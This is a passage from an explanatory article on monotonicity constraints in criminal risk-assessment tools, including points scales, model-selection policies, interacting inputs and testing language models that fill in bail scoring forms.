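The better results can't be attributed to the constraints, because Singh and Castillo also had 17 times as much data as the current tool's developers. They constrained both replacements and did not train an unconstrained version of either, so the study can't show whether the constraints helped or hurt performance. It does show that a simple constrained formula can match a more complex constrained one.

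The two constrained models also differed in how much their rates of wrongly flagged people varied between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The largest gap was 11.4 percentage points for the boosted trees and 2.5 for the points scale.

Singh and Castillo's constraints guarantee that progress never raises the score. They write that the constraints ensure progress lowers it, which is too strong, because a weight can be zero and progress on that fact then leaves the score unchanged. Inmates who finish a course because they expect a better score could therefore not get one.

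The last row of the table comes from a policy for choosing among equally good models. Singh and Castillo found 78 points scales with similar accuracy but quite different weights, and gave each inmate the lowest score from any of them. If every scale scores a worse record at least as high as a better one, the worse record's lowest score can't be below the better record's. They also tested picking one of the 78 at random for each inmate, which could give the worse record a lower score because that inmate might get a more lenient scale.

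Replacing a model with a newer version can cause the same problem. An inmate could make progress between two evaluations and still get a higher risk score because the model's weights had changed.

### What the guarantee leaves out

If a constraint is wrong, it can cause errors that more data won't fix. In the earlier invented example, the rearrest rate was 50% for people with two theft convictions but 30% for those who also had a manslaughter conviction. A model that can't lower its risk estimate for an added conviction fits these rates best by giving both groups the same prediction, which is 48% if the first group is nine times as large. That understates the larger group's risk by 2 points and overstates the smaller group's by 18, yet the model would still pass a monotonicity check.

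Forcing the curve to rise or stay flat also removes a useful warning. In an unconstrained model, a violation often means that the data were too thin or that something like treatment or detention had distorted them. The constraint hides the violation without fixing the data. Designers should therefore train an unconstrained version first and find out where and why it moves the wrong way before they constrain it.

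The guarantee covers the inputs on the designer's list, but one change to a person's record can affect several inputs. Suppose a model uses the number of felonies and the share of convictions that were violent, and an increase in either can only raise the score. A man with two violent convictions has a share of 100%. If he is then convicted of a nonviolent felony, the share falls to 67%, and his score may go down even though the model satisfies both constraints. Abbas and colleagues avoided this by dropping any input that repeated information about a constrained input in another form. A tester can catch the problem by adding the conviction to the record and recalculating every input, instead of editing a single number.

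### Letting a language model fill in the form

None of these methods applies directly to a language model that reads a case file, because the model has no single input for felonies whose weight or curve could be constrained. A developer could train the model on pairs of cases and penalize it when its judgments move in the wrong direction, but as with any penalty, this would guarantee nothing beyond the pairs checked.

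Correcting finished answers is more practical. For each defendant, the court's software could run the model on a ladder of records and apply isotonic regression to the answers. In the earlier ladder of 24, 30, 36, 30 and 48 months, a man with two convictions got 36 months and an otherwise identical man with five got 30. After correction, both would get 33. This method needs several answers per defendant and corrects only for the facts varied in the ladder. If the software generated new answers each time, random variation could still put two defendants in the wrong order, so it would have to store the answers and reuse them for identical cases.

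The most promising option is to have the language model read the file and fill in a form, with entries such as the number of felonies and the number of missed hearings, and then use a constrained formula to turn the form into a score. Several recent systems divide the work similarly. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) describes language models that propose items for a medical checklist instead of predicting the outcome themselves. *J-Miner* (2026) describes scorecards that add or subtract points for yes/no facts extracted from text. Of 96 weights in these scorecards, 95 had the same sign as the fact's effect when considered alone, even though the signs were not constrained. A court that needed a guarantee would have to constrain the sign of every weight.

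Once the form is filled in, the scores are certain to follow the right order, but the language model can still make errors when filling it in. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports that a model restating the inputs to a credit score changed late payments in the past two years to late payments in the past two months. Such errors were rare in that study, but on a bail form the same error would leave out most of a defendant's missed hearings. A model can also invent facts, as LexGuard's agents did in the methamphetamine case described earlier.

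A monotonicity check on the final score would miss many of the errors a model makes when filling in the scoring form. Suppose the formula gives two points for each felony and two for a missed hearing. A man with two felonies and one missed hearing gets six points, and with a third felony he should get eight. If the model overlooks the missed hearing when the third felony is added, he gets six again. The check allows ties, so the model passes even though it filled in the form incorrectly.

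The tester no longer has to rely only on looking for reversals. Even though nobody knows whether a defendant should get bail, the tester can compare each form with the case file and report how often each entry, such as the number of felonies, is wrong. This is a much stronger test, and it works for counts and dates. Entries that require judgment, such as whether the defendant's ties to the community are weak, may have no known right answer, so case pairs are still useful for them. For example, adding a felony should not change how the model rates his community ties.

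The formula also leaves out anything that isn't on the form, such as a letter from an employer who has promised the man a job. A court may want someone to read that letter and adjust the result. If a judge does this, the consistency of the final decision depends on the judge. If the language model does it, with the score added to its prompt, a longer record could again lead to a more lenient recommendation, and the tester would have to run the full monotonicity check on the model's final answer.
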